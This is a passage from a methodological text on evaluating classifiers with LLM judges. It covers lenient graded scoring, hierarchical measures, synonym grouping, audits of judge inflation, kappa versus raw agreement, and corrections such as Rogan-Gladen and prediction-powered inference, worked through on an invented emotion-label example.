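Some benchmarks turn graded verdicts into a single average. *Bridging Coarse and Fine Recognition* (Yi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents an image recogniser for children's educational cameras. The paper's judge, GPT-4, gives 1.0 if the answer and the label are synonyms, 0.8 if one is a broader term for the other, and 0 otherwise. "Vegetable" scores 0.8 when the label is "bok choy". The scheme doesn't distinguish slightly broader terms from much broader ones, so "plant" should also score 0.8.

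That is a bad measure of whether a classifier can separate labels, though it may be reasonable for a toy that should say something true about a child's photo. A model that always gives a true but broad answer scores 80%, the same as a model that names the exact category 80% of the time and is wrong otherwise.

The scheme also changed the models' ranking. On ImageNet, Finedefics-8B, a model built to make fine distinctions, led InternVL2.5-4B 22.3% to 15.5% under exact match, but InternVL led 54.7% to 31.8% under the judge. Synonyms and broad answers may each explain part of this reversal, but the published averages don't separate the two.

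In the invented example, a judge could reasonably treat annoyance as a kind of anger and disappointment as a kind of sadness. Each neighbouring label would then earn 0.8. Model A would score 0.65 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 85%, more than the lenient yes-or-no judge gave it. Random guessing would score 45%.

A tree of categories allows finer steps. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues use two measures, hierarchical precision and hierarchical recall. For each answer, they list all the categories on the path from the top of the tree to the answer, including both ends, and do the same for the reference label. Then

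hierarchical precision = shared categories ÷ categories on the answer's path

hierarchical recall = shared categories ÷ categories on the reference label's path

They average each measure over all items. Precision falls when an answer contains false information, and recall falls when it leaves out true information.

Suppose the invented benchmark has "emotion" at the top of its tree. Below it are "hostility", which contains "anger" and "annoyance", and "unhappiness", which contains "sadness" and "disappointment". If a text's reference label is "anger", its path is "emotion", "hostility", "anger".

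| Answer (invented data) | Categories on its path | Shared with anger | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Hostility | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Annoyance | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Sadness | 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Hierarchical precision and recall separate a vague answer from a wrong one. "Hostility" is true but incomplete, so it lowers only recall, while "annoyance" lowers both. In tests on photos of species, GPT-4 scored highest on most measures, but Qwen-VL-Chat beat it on hierarchical precision. GPT-4's answers were more specific but more often wrong in their details, which exact match alone wouldn't have shown.

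But both measures give wrong answers a lot of credit. Model A would score 85% on each, and random guessing would score 58%, because every answer shares at least the top category with the reference label. Leaving that category out would lower the score for guessing to 37.5%. In one of the paper's examples, the label is Stirling Castle, the answer is a French château, and both measures give 0.83.

The scores also depend on how many levels the tree has. Adding "negative emotion" between "emotion" and the two groups would raise the score for the same answer, annoyance for an angry text, from 0.67 to 0.75. Scores from different trees are therefore not comparable. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues acknowledge that even a tree made by experts can be more detailed in some branches than in others. Their scores for free answers also depend on the mapping described earlier, which matched the human placement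 less than half the time.

Hierarchical measures make sense when a reliable tree already exists, as it does for species, and when readers want to know how far off the errors are. They should appear next to strict accuracy, not replace it.

### Grouping synonyms before scoring

The last design puts decisions about what labels mean in a table that people can read before scoring starts. Lian, Sun and colleagues (2025) needed such a table in *OV-MER* because they let models use any words to describe the emotions in film and television clips, and a plain string comparison would treat "joyful" and "happy" as unrelated. Their dataset contains 236 emotion labels, and most clips have two to four.

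Before scoring, a program replaces each word with the name of its group and removes duplicates. It then compares the two sets of groups:

precision = groups in both sets ÷ groups in the model's answer

recall = groups in both sets ÷ groups in the reference labels

The final score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). A model can't improve this score just by listing every emotion, because the extra groups reduce its precision.

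By default, GPT-3.5 receives all the labels and is asked to group those with the same meaning. Lian and colleagues point out that this is expensive, and that nobody could reproduce the results if OpenAI withdrew that version of the model. They therefore offer an alternative based on five emotion wheels, which are diagrams with a few core emotions in the centre and more precise ones further out. GPT-3.5 supplied synonyms and word forms for the emotions on the wheels, but the resulting table can stay fixed.

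The table can group labels narrowly or broadly. The narrowest groups merge only forms of the same word, such as "happy" and "happiness", and wider ones also merge synonyms. The widest groups merge emotions that map to the same emotion in the middle or at the centre of an emotion wheel.

The widest groups inflate scores again. Suppose the reference label is "anger" and a model answers "angry, annoyed". If anger and annoyance are separate groups, precision is 0.5, recall is 1 and the score is 0.67. If an emotion wheel places annoyance under anger, both words fall into one group at the centre and the score is 1, because the wrong label no longer counts as an error. The score of a model that answered only "annoyed" would rise from 0 to 1.

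In the invented example, putting each pair of neighbours in one group would raise model A's score from 65% to 90% and random guessing from 25% to 50%. A table of these groups is completely consistent and involves no judge during scoring, but it inflates the result more than the lenient judge did.

The middle level of the wheel has a different problem. A core emotion such as anger may have several finer emotions beyond it, and the method moves it outwards by picking one. This turns a broad answer into a specific one that the model never gave, which can then match the label by chance, as with forced mapping.

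Grouping works well when answers are short and the same words recur. Anyone can inspect the table, correct it and rescore every model with almost no work. Grouping works badly for long answers and for words with several meanings. "Upset" could belong with anger or with sadness, so it is safer to leave it out of the table and have a person or a stricter judge decide.

A program should check the table for the most damaging mistake, which is a group containing two labels that the scoring rule treats as different. This check is worth running even if every pairing looks harmless. If one person lists "irritation" as a synonym of anger and another lists it as a synonym of annoyance, a program that merges connected words will put anger and annoyance in the same group, although nobody decided that they mean the same thing.

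## Auditing a judged score for inflation

Even a strict judge can accept wrong answers, and the only way to find out how many is to have people check some of its verdicts. Checking every answer by hand would make the judge unnecessary. An audit therefore concentrates on the answers that the judge accepted but exact match rejected, because nearly all the inflation must come from them.

### The steps of an audit

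Once there is a written rule for what counts as correct, the audit has six steps:

1. Score every answer with both exact match and the judge. Save the answer, the reference label and both verdicts.
2. Sort the answers into four groups: those that both scorers accept, those that only the judge accepts, those that only exact match accepts, and those that both reject. The third group should be almost empty. If it isn't, either the judge or the program that reads its verdicts is faulty.
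3. Count the judge-only answers for each pair of reference label and answer. A few large counts suggest overlapping labels, while many small ones suggest a careless judge.
4. Draw a random sample of the judge-only answers and another of the answers that both scorers reject.
5. Mix the two samples and give them to at least two people, along with the rule and the definitions of the labels. Hide the judge's verdicts and the name of the model. Let the checkers mark a reference label as wrong.
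6. Multiply the share of wrong answers in the judge-only sample by the size of that group to estimate the inflation. The share of correct answers in the other sample shows how much credit the judge withheld.

Mixing the samples matters because people who receive only judge-only answers know that the judge accepted all of them.

Checkers who can't see the verdicts may still apply the rule differently. Yen (2026), in *Attribution Gaps in Zero-Training LLM+OVOD Pipelines*, studied a system in which one model names the objects in a photo and another draws a box around each. Many boxes matched nothing in the photo collection's own annotations, so Yen estimated how many still enclosed a real object. In one audit, two people judged boxes without seeing the system's labels. The instructions excluded regions such as sky and wall, but one checker counted seven of eight such boxes as objects. Yen replaced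 that checker after seeing the result. The estimated share of boxes that enclosed a real object was 83% with the checker who was replaced, 77% with the replacement and 66% with the other checker.

Yen had also mixed in 100 boxes with known answers, and both final checkers did well on them. The checkers still differed by 11 points, probably because the known cases were clearer than the disputed ones. The known cases in an emotion benchmark should therefore include some difficult ones, such as the answer "annoyance" for a plainly angry text. The auditor should decide in advance how many mistakes disqualify a checker.

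### How precise a sample of 100 is

In the original version of the invented emotion example, exact match accepts 600 of model A's 1,000 answers and the judge accepts 800. Of the 200 judge-only answers, 45 are correct, though the auditor doesn't know this yet. A random sample of 100 would contain 22 or 23 correct answers on average. For a share p in a sample of n answers, the usual 95% margin of error is

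margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

With p = 0.225 and n = 100, the margin of error is about 8 points either way. Judge-only answers are a fifth of all answers, so this is about 1.6 points of overall accuracy, and the auditor would estimate the inflation at about 15.5 points, give or take 1.6. The true margin is smaller, about 1.2 points, because the formula assumes that the sample is a small part of the group, and here it is half.

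If the auditor had instead drawn 100 answers from all 1,000, only about 20 would have been judge-only, and the margin of error on the inflation estimate would have been about 7 points.

The 200 answers that both scorers reject include 5 correct synonyms, so a sample of 100 would probably contain two or three. If it contained none, a common rule of thumb would put the upper limit on the share of correct answers at 3 divided by the sample size, here 3%, or 0.6 points of overall accuracy.

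In the example, a program can do part of this checking by rejecting the 155 judge-only answers that name a different label. People can then check all 45 remaining answers, which don't use the exact wording of any label. Sampling becomes necessary when most answers are free text, or when the rule accepts a neighbouring label for some items but not for others.

### A real audit where the judge did well

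Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of audit in *Inside-Out*, a study of whether language models know facts that they fail to state. They sampled about 1,000 answers to each of roughly 1,700 questions from three models. When an answer failed exact match, a judge, Qwen2.5 14B, compared it with the reference answer. The researchers then checked by hand 540 answers that only the judge had accepted and 540 that it had rejected, divided equally among the three models and four kinds of question.

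For questions about whom a person is married to, they found the following:

| Group | Answers | Checked by hand | Judge was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match accepts | 669 | none | assumed |
| Only the judge accepts | 2,887 | 135 | 129 |
| Both reject | 311,324 | 135 | 135 |

About 96% of the checked answers that only the judge accepted were correct, which suggests that about 2,757 of all 2,887 such answers were correct. Exact match accepted only a fifth of the correct answers, and the judge accepted most of the rest. The judge also accepted an estimated 130 wrong answers, about 4% of everything it accepted.

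Leniency did little harm here because Gekhman and colleagues chose questions with a single, specific answer. They left out questions such as where a person was born, because a city, a region and a country could all be correct. The judge only had to decide whether two names referred to the same person, and its prompt broke that decision into steps. Answers naming different spouses don't overlap the way the labels "anger" and "annoyance" do, so the 96% is weak evidence about benchmarks with overlapping labels.

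Even on these questions, the judge was less reliable when the answer was a manufacturer. The published averages imply that about 11% of the manufacturer answers that only the judge accepted were wrong, possibly because related companies often have similar names.

The sample of rejected answers is weak evidence that the judge recognised nearly all the correct ones. The researchers found no mistakes in 135 rejected answers and reported that the judge had recognised 100% of the correct answers, though they note that the true figure is probably slightly lower. By the rule of thumb above, up to 2.2% of the rejected answers could still be correct. That would be about 6,800 answers, twice the estimated number of correct answers that the judge accepted. The real number is probably far smaller, because most rejected answers are presumably the names of other people. But when a group is this large,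 an auditor should check more of it, starting with the answers that most resemble the reference.

Gekhman and colleagues also noticed that the judge's reasoning sometimes reached the right conclusion but its verdict gave the wrong letter. They fixed this with simple rules that compared the two. An auditor should check for such mismatches before attributing a wrong verdict to faulty reasoning about the labels.

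### Control tests with known answers

Some tests need very little labelling because the auditor writes the answers and so knows the correct verdicts. The table shows the results five such tests would give in the invented example if the four labels were equally common and model A chose from the list.

| Control test (invented data) | An error-free judge accepts (%) | The invented judge accepts (%) |
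|---|---|---|
| Replace each correct answer with the neighbouring label | 0 | 60 |
| Answer "a negative emotion" for every text | 0 | not specified |
| Answer "anger" for every text | 25 | 42.5 |
| Shuffle the reference labels among the texts | about 25 | about 42.5 |
| Submit the reference label itself | 100 | 100 |

The first test is the most direct because it measures how often the judge accepts a neighbouring label, but it works only on texts where that label is clearly wrong under the rule. In the closest published precedent, *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave 13 judges deliberately wrong answers to factual questions. Some were random answers of the same type, such as another person's name, and others were plausible mistakes, such as saying that Iceland is made up of glaciers instead of volcanoes.

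On science questions, some judges rejected plausible wrong answers much less often than random ones. Llama 3.1 8B rejected 84.5% of the random answers but only 46.5% of the plausible ones. For Qwen 2.5 72B, the figures were 85.5% and 69.4%. GPT-5 rejected 98.9% of the plausible answers, so a strong judge can pass this test. However, the researchers used only plausible answers that all 13 judges had identified as wrong when asked directly. A judge may reject "annoyance" for an angry text less often, because that answer is partly true.

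The second test checks whether the judge accepts generic answers. All four emotions are negative, so "a negative emotion" is true of every text but never identifies a category. In the nearest precedent, Thakur and colleagues found that judges often accepted underspecified trivia answers, but those were mistakes a model had made, not answers the researchers had planted.

Thakur and colleagues tested their judges by submitting one constant answer to every trivia question, first "Yes" and then "Sure". Some judges accepted many of these answers, notably Llama 2 70B, even though it agreed fairly well with people on real answers. The researchers suggest that an unrelated answer may confuse a judge into assessing one of the reference answers instead. On a classification benchmark, a constant label is more informative than "Yes", because a judged score well above that label's share of the items shows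 that the judge accepts it on items whose reference label is different.

Shuffling a system's answers breaks their link to the reference labels, so the score should fall to about the level of guessing. Yen shuffled a system's labels among the boxes and scored them by embedding similarity. With CLIP's text vectors, the score fell only from 0.456 to 0.330, so most of it didn't depend on naming the right object. With another text encoder, Sentence-BERT, it fell from 0.224 to 0.003.

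Shuffling the labels can give misleading results when the judge sees the item or can already answer it. Lee and colleagues replaced the reference answers with random wrong ones and told the judges to grade against them. On one set of questions, GPT-4o accepted only 26.8% of the answers that matched the new reference, apparently because it relied on its own knowledge, while GPT-5 accepted 98.7%. A judge that behaves like GPT-4o would accept few answers on shuffled labels and look strict, even if it accepts neighbouring labels when the references are correct. Replacing the graded answers avoids this problem because the reference labels stay correct.

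A judge that rejects everything would pass the first two tests, so the auditor also needs answers that the judge should accept, such as the reference labels themselves and known synonyms ("rage" for anger). The reference labels are worth including because some of the judges that Thakur and colleagues tested occasionally rejected answers identical to the reference.

*LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) shows why both kinds of test are necessary. The judges compared two answers and either chose the better one or declared a tie. When the answers were identical, two judges declared a tie in all 102 trials, whether the instructions were neutral or strict. When one answer was better, the same judges chose it 82% and 87% of the time under neutral instructions, but only 59% and 79% under strict ones. If the test had used only identical answers, all four combinations of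 judge and instructions would have looked equally good.

A judge can also pass a test overall but be weak on one kind of item. Usami and colleagues ran a larger test of another judge, which met their overall standard under strict instructions but chose the better answer in only 58 of 154 cases about following precise instructions. An auditor should therefore report control tests separately for each pair of neighbouring labels.

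Control tests can't replace the human check, because they don't show how often the classifier gives the answers that the judge wrongly accepts.

### Why raw agreement misleads

Researchers often validate a judge by reporting how often it agrees with people. This percentage can be high even for a poor judge, because two graders who both accept most answers will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

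κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader accepts. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

In the invented example, the judge and an error-free human checker both accept 645 answers and both reject 195, so they agree on 84%. The judge accepts 80% and the human accepts 65%. By chance, they would both accept 0.80 × 0.65 = 52% and both reject 0.20 × 0.35 = 7%, a total of 59%. Kappa is therefore (0.84 − 0.59) ÷ (1 − 0.59) = 0.61.

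The next table compares this judge with three other graders of the same answers. The balanced judge makes as many mistakes as the lenient one, but half are wrong answers it accepts and half are correct answers it rejects.

| Grader (invented data) | Agreement with human (%) | Kappa | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 84 | 0.61 | 155 | 5 | 80 |
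| Balanced judge | 84 | 0.65 | 80 | 80 | 65 |
| Exact match | 95 | 0.89 | 0 | 50 | 60 |
| Accepts everything | 65 | 0.00 | 350 | 0 | 100 |

Kappa is enough to identify the grader that accepts everything, but it is nearly the same for the lenient judge and the balanced one, even though the scores they give differ by 15 points. An audit report should therefore include the two error counts alongside kappa.

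In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) audited programs and LLM judges that decide whether an answer contains false claims. They compared the verdicts with human labels for 900 answers and found that many of the automatic graders erred mostly in one direction. The instruction was often the cause. When it treated everything missing from the reference answer as false, the judge penalised true details. Changing the instruction to ask about factual correctness reduced that bias for most combinations of judge and model. Two people agreed at a kappa of 0.81, well above any of the automatic graders. Agreement between people is a useful yardstick for a judge, because people don't agree perfectly either.

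*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) contains the largest comparison of agreement and kappa, covering 21 judges from nine providers. On MT-Bench, a benchmark where the judge picks the better of two answers or declares a tie, agreement exceeded kappa by 33.8 to 41.3 points. The best judge by kappa, Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed with people 84.9% of the time but had a kappa of 0.51.

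Chance alone doesn't seem to explain such a large gap between agreement and kappa. Norman and colleagues put chance agreement at about one third. At that rate, 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of 0.77, less than 8 points lower. The rest probably comes from comparisons that people called a tie, which the agreement figure leaves out and kappa seems to include.

The average gap was smaller on the other two benchmarks (23.7 and 10.2 points), so readers can't convert agreement into kappa by subtracting a standard amount. The ranking of the judges also changed between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench but the twentieth-highest on JudgeBench, which tests whether judges recognise objectively correct answers. A judge's results on one benchmark are therefore a poor substitute for auditing it on the benchmark where it will be used.

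A judge can give the same verdicts every time and still be biased. For example, a judge that always accepts "annoyance" for anger would be perfectly consistent. When Norman and colleagues repeated the same comparisons, Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent judge, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1, but it was also the most biased towards answers in a particular position.

The correction for chance matters most when nearly all the verdicts are the same. In the *Inside-Out* audit, exact match agreed with the estimated human verdicts on 99.1% of the answers about spouses, even though it missed four fifths of the correct answers. Its kappa, calculated from the published counts, is only 0.32.

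But kappa can also be low when graders agree on most items. Yen's two final checkers agreed on 89 of the 100 disputed boxes, but their kappa was only 0.57 because they judged most of the boxes to be real objects. Over all 200 boxes, including those with known answers, they agreed on 92% and kappa was 0.82.

For the same reason, the auditor shouldn't calculate the judge's kappa from the judge-only sample alone. The judge accepted every answer in that sample, so kappa would be zero even if 99% of the answers were correct. The auditor has to combine the groups, weighting each by its size in the full benchmark.

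Thakur and colleagues prefer a related measure, Scott's pi, which calculates chance agreement from the average of the two graders' acceptance rates. They object that kappa treats a difference between those rates as given, although a lenient judge's higher rate is part of what an audit should detect. The choice hardly matters in the invented example, where pi is 0.60 and kappa is 0.61. In Thakur and colleagues' trivia tests, some judges agreed with people on more than 90% of answers but gave scores over 10 points away from the human scores. When pi was above 0.80, the two scores were within about 5 points of each other.

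### When finer verdicts are too unstable to report

An auditor may want the judge to explain each disagreement as well as count it, for example by separating synonyms from neighbouring labels. Yen did something similar with 771 object names that the system had used but the photo collection didn't include. LLM judges compared each name with the collection's own label for the same part of the photo and classified it as a synonym, a more specific term or a different object.

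Yen decided in advance that the main judge needed a kappa of at least 0.6 against a person's sorting of 50 names. It reached 0.51, so Yen did not report the three-way split. When Yen merged synonyms and more specific terms into one group, kappa rose to between 0.65 and 0.80 for the three judge set-ups. These figures are less reliable, because Yen decided to merge them after seeing the first result and calculated kappa from only 37 names.

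The broader conclusion still held in all three set-ups. The system's boxes matched the collection's annotations 82% to 87% of the time when the name meant the same object, and 12% to 14% of the time when it meant a different one. The judges couldn't reliably separate synonyms from more specific terms, but their judgments could support a claim about that difference in match rates.

Merging groups helps only if the difference between them doesn't affect the score. On the emotion benchmark, a judge might agree better with people if it no longer had to separate synonyms from neighbouring labels, but the audit needs that distinction because synonyms are correct and neighbouring labels are incorrect. If the judge can't separate them reliably, people have to sort the answers.

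## Correcting a judged score with human labels

Several formulas use the human labels from an audit to correct the judge's score and estimate true accuracy. In the original version of the invented emotion example, each formula corrects the judge's score of 80% to the true accuracy of 65%. The formulas need different numbers of human labels and make different assumptions about the calibration set, the answers that have both a judge verdict and a human label. They all treat the human labels as correct.

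### Adding up the groups

The simplest estimate uses the groups from the audit. It counts every exact match as correct, then adds the correct answers that people found among the rest:

estimated accuracy = exact-match share + (judge-only share × share of those that are correct) + (share that both scorers reject × share of those that are correct)

For model A, exact match accepts 60% of the answers. Another 20% are judge-only answers, of which 22.5% are correct. Both scorers reject the last 20%, of which 2.5% are correct. The estimate is

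0.60 + 0.20 × 0.225 + 0.20 × 0.025 = 0.65

People need to check only a random sample from each of the last two groups. This method assumes that every exact match is correct, which is false when reference labels are wrong. If 5% of model A's exact matches repeated a faulty label, the estimate would be 3 points too high. Checking a sample of exact matches can limit this risk. If people checked 180 and found no mistakes, the upper limit on the share of wrong exact matches would be 3 ÷ 180, or 1.7%, by the rule of thumb from the audit. The estimate could then be too high by at most about 1 point.

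### Working backwards from the judge's error rates

The Rogan-Gladen estimator doesn't use exact match. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and Lee and colleagues apply it to LLM judges. It starts from the earlier formula for judged accuracy, with θ for true accuracy, q₁ for sensitivity and q₀ for specificity. Collecting the terms that contain θ turns that formula into

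judged accuracy = (q₀ + q₁ − 1)θ + (1 − q₀)

Solving for θ gives the estimator:

θ = (judged accuracy + q₀ − 1) ÷ (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

The invented judge has a sensitivity of 645/650 and a specificity of 195/350, so

θ = (0.800 + 0.557 − 1) ÷ (0.992 + 0.557 − 1) = 0.357 ÷ 0.549 = 0.65

The same formula gives the true accuracy at which a judge's two kinds of error cancel out. Lee and colleagues put it at (1 − q₀) ÷ (2 − q₀ − q₁), which is 98.3% for the invented judge. If the judge's error rates stayed the same, it would overrate any classifier less accurate than that.

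The denominator, known as Youden's J, is the difference between how often the judge accepts correct answers and how often it accepts wrong ones. Here it is 99.2% minus 44.3%, or about 0.55. Dividing by a number below 1 magnifies any error in the inputs. A 1-point error in estimated specificity moves the corrected score by about 0.6 points. If the judge rejected only 10% of wrong answers, J would be 0.09 and the same error would move the corrected score by 3.8 points. If J is zero, the judge accepts right and wrong answers equally often, and its score contains no information about accuracy.

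The confidence interval therefore has to include the uncertainty in the judge's error rates as well as in its score. Lee and colleagues base theirs on this variance:

variance = [p(1 − p) ÷ n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀) ÷ m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁) ÷ m₁] ÷ (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Here p is judged accuracy, n is the number of answers the judge scored, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of wrong and correct answers in the calibration set. The three terms in the square brackets reflect the uncertainty in judged accuracy, specificity and sensitivity. Before computing the interval, Lee and colleagues add one success and one failure to the counts behind each error rate, so that a judge with no observed errors isn't treated as perfect. They make a similar adjustment to judged accuracy.

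Suppose people label 200 further answers from model A and find 130 correct and 70 wrong. The judge had accepted 129 of the correct answers and rejected 39 of the wrong ones, which matches its true error rates. The 95% interval runs from about 56% to 74%. This excludes the judge's 80% but is wide for 200 labels.

In simulations where the judge had a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.9, intervals of this kind contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. The usual interval around the uncorrected score almost always did not contain it, except at a few values of the true accuracy where the judge's errors cancelled out.

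### Choosing which answers to label

Lee and colleagues also calculate how to divide a fixed number of labels between wrong and correct answers. For an accurate judge, the interval is shortest when

m₀ ÷ m₁ ≈ (1 ÷ p − 1) × √[(1 − q₀) ÷ (1 − q₁)]

More human labels should go to either correct or wrong answers, whichever the judge gets wrong more often, with an adjustment for how many answers it accepts. For model A, the ratio of wrong to correct answers should be about 1.9, so 200 labels should cover about 131 wrong answers and 69 correct ones. With unlimited judge verdicts, this split would reduce the margin of error from 7.6 points to 5.9.

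The gain is harder to get in practice because the formula uses the error rates that the labels are supposed to measure. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating them from a pilot set, for example ten correct and ten wrong answers. Suppose the invented judge accepts all ten correct answers and rejects six of the ten wrong ones. Ten correct answers are too few to show how rarely this judge rejects a correct answer, so with one success and one failure added to each count, its estimated sensitivity is 92% instead of 99%. The procedure then gives a sample of 128 correct and 72 wrong answers, which is almost the same as a random sample.

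People also have to check answers to learn which are wrong, so they would have to label about 370 randomly sampled answers from model A to find 131 wrong ones. The method is more useful to someone who already has many labelled answers and only needs to choose which ones to run through the judge.

### Adding the average difference

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, avoids the division. It adds the average difference between the human and judge verdicts to the judge's score, counting acceptance as 1 and rejection as 0:

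estimated accuracy = judged accuracy + average of (human verdict − judge verdict)

For model A, the difference is −1 for the 155 wrong answers that the judge accepted, +1 for the 5 correct answers that it rejected, and 0 for the rest. The average is −150 ÷ 1,000, or −0.15. Adding this to the judged score of 0.80 gives 0.65. In practice, the average comes from the calibration set.

A refined version, PPI++, adjusts how much the estimate relies on the judge:

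estimated accuracy = human score on the calibration set + λ × (judged accuracy on all answers − judged accuracy on the calibration set)

The estimate ignores the judge when λ = 0 and is ordinary PPI when λ = 1. The best value depends on how well the judge's verdicts predict the human ones, and is about 0.78 in the invented example.

Suppose a random calibration set is slightly harder than the benchmark, so that people accept 63% of its answers and the judge accepts 78%, compared with 80% on the full benchmark. PPI adds the judge's 2-point difference to the human score, giving 63 + (80 − 78) = 65%. PPI++ first multiplies that difference by a weight of 0.78, giving 63 + 0.78 × 2 = 64.6%. PPI++ is slightly less accurate in this sample, but its error is smaller on average.

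### Which method needs fewer labels

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that PPI is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen estimator when the calibration set is random, the samples are large, and the judge is better than chance but not perfect. It also proves that no method using the same two sets of verdicts can be more precise than PPI++ with the best λ.

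The difference is largest for weak judges. In their simulations, PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than those from ordinary PPI. When the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, the Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

Chen and colleagues then tested the methods on people's choices between answers from Claude Opus 4 and three other models. They had 414 to 494 comparisons per pair of models, used the human verdicts for a random 10%, and let GPT-4o mini or GPT-5.2 judge them all. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average widths of the 90% intervals were:

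| Method | Average width of the interval |
|---|---|
| PPI++ | 0.27 to 0.30 |
| PPI | 0.35 to 0.44 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.76 to 0.96 |

The Rogan-Gladen intervals always contained the true value, but only because they covered most of the scale. These judges were poor, with a Youden's J between 0.14 and 0.46, so the difference should be smaller with a good judge.

Even for the best intervals, the judges don't seem to have reduced the number of human verdicts needed in this test. By the standard formula, the same 41 to 49 verdicts without any judge would give a 90% interval about 0.24 to 0.26 wide.

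The next table compares the methods on the invented example. It assumes 200 human labels and an unlimited number of answers with the same proportions as model A's, so that all the uncertainty comes from the labels.

| Method (invented data) | Answers that people label | 95% margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 200 at random | 6.6 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 200 at random | 7.6 |
| PPI | 200 at random | 5.1 |
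| PPI++ | 200 at random | 5.0 |
| Exact match and human labels, no judge | 200 that exact match rejects | 1.8 |
| Adding up the groups | 100 judge-only, 100 that both reject | 1.7 |

The Rogan-Gladen estimator does worse than ignoring the judge. Adding up the groups does far better than any other method that uses the judge, but nearly all of the improvement comes from exact match. If people accept the exact matches and check 200 of the other answers, the margin is 1.8 points without any judge.

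The last two methods, unlike the others, assume that exact matches are correct. They also lose their advantage when exact match accepts very few answers, as it does for models that reply in long sentences.

### Restricting the judge's error rates

When there are very few human labels, the judge's estimated error rates can be far from the real ones. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the model's failure rate and the judge's two error rates together, but keeps each error rate within a plausible range. By default, this range is a 75% interval calculated from the human labels.

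The gains over PPI++ and similar methods were modest. On toxic comments and unsafe chatbot replies, the average squared error fell by up to about 9%, which makes the typical error about 5% smaller. The reduction in squared error reached about 23% and just over 30% when the researchers also grouped answers by the judge's confidence and estimated error rates separately for each group.

This method gives little extra protection against a lenient judge. If the range assumed for the judge's error rate excludes the real rate, it adds a bias that more data doesn't remove, so assuming in advance that the judge rejects most wrong answers would be a mistake. Grouping answers by the judge's confidence may also help less when labels overlap, if judges are as confident in their false acceptances as Yu and colleagues found. Grouping answers by pairs of labels seems more promising, but Shen and colleagues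 didn't test it.

### When the calibration set contains different errors

All these corrections can fail if the calibration set doesn't resemble the answers being scored. The invented judge rejects distant labels far more often than neighbouring ones, so its measured specificity depends on which errors the calibration set contains. The table shows each method's estimate for model A, whose true accuracy is 65%, with five calibration sets. The correct answers in each set have the same mix of exact labels and synonyms as model A's.

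| Calibration set (invented data) | Measured specificity (%) | Adding up the groups (%) | Rogan-Gladen (%) | PPI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix of errors as model A | 55.7 | 65.0 | 65.0 | 65.0 |
| All errors name the neighbouring label | 40.0 | 64.2 | 51.0 | 59.5 |
| Half neighbouring, half distant | 67.5 | 66.1 | 71.2 | 69.1 |
| All errors name a distant label | 95.0 | 74.7 | 79.6 | 78.8 |
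| Same mix of errors, but only 50% of answers correct | 55.7 | 63.0 | 65.0 | 58.2 |

If the calibration set contains only distant errors, the judge looks strict and the Rogan-Gladen estimator leaves the score almost unchanged at 79.6%. If the set contains only neighbouring errors, the estimator overcorrects to 51%. Adding more labels of the same kind would narrow the interval around the wrong estimate without correcting it.

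The last row shows the main argument for the Rogan-Gladen estimator. Unlike PPI, it still works when the calibration set is easier or harder than the benchmark, as long as the judge's error rates are the same on both. Lee and colleagues confirmed this in simulations where the true accuracy was 50% on the test answers and between 25% and 75% on the calibration answers. Chen and colleagues assumed a random calibration set, so their result doesn't contradict this.

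A classifier's accuracy and its mix of errors probably change together. A better classifier is likely to make fewer distant errors, so a larger share of its remaining wrong answers would be neighbouring labels. The judge's specificity would then be lower for the better classifier, which is a reason not to reuse the judge's error rates from one classifier to correct another's score.

The simplest safeguard is to draw the calibration set at random from the answers being scored, so that its mix of errors differs from theirs only by chance. If that is impossible, Lee and colleagues suggest dividing the answers into groups on which the judge may behave differently, for example by length, then correcting the score in each group and averaging the results, weighted by group size. For a classifier, a program can group answers by whether they name the reference label, a neighbouring label, a distant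 label or none of these.

The Rogan-Gladen estimator fails in a group where every answer is wrong, because there are no correct answers to estimate sensitivity from. The share of answers that human labelers mark correct is a better estimate for such a group.

### More than two verdicts

Some judges choose from several verdicts, such as "specific", "generic" and "wrong". The Rogan-Gladen estimator extends to these cases. For each verdict a,

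share of answers that receive verdict a = Σ (chance of verdict a when the true category is b) × (true share of b), summed over all b

The calibration set supplies the rates, and solving the equations together gives the true share of each verdict. But the number of rates to estimate grows quickly with the number of verdicts, from two rates for two verdicts to 30 for six.

Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that sorted 1,000 papers into six grades but used the middle grades too often. They corrected its counts with 200 labelled papers. For "weak accept", the true number was 250, and the judge's count averaged 312 before correction and 265 after. For "strong accept", the true number was 50, and the average went from 43 to 57, so the correction didn't reduce the error. The corrected counts also varied more from run to run.

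Accuracy depends only on which answers are correct, so merging the verdicts into "correct" and "not correct" before the correction reduces the number of human labels needed. Reporting the share of generic answers as well requires keeping the verdicts separate.

### How many labels a judge can save

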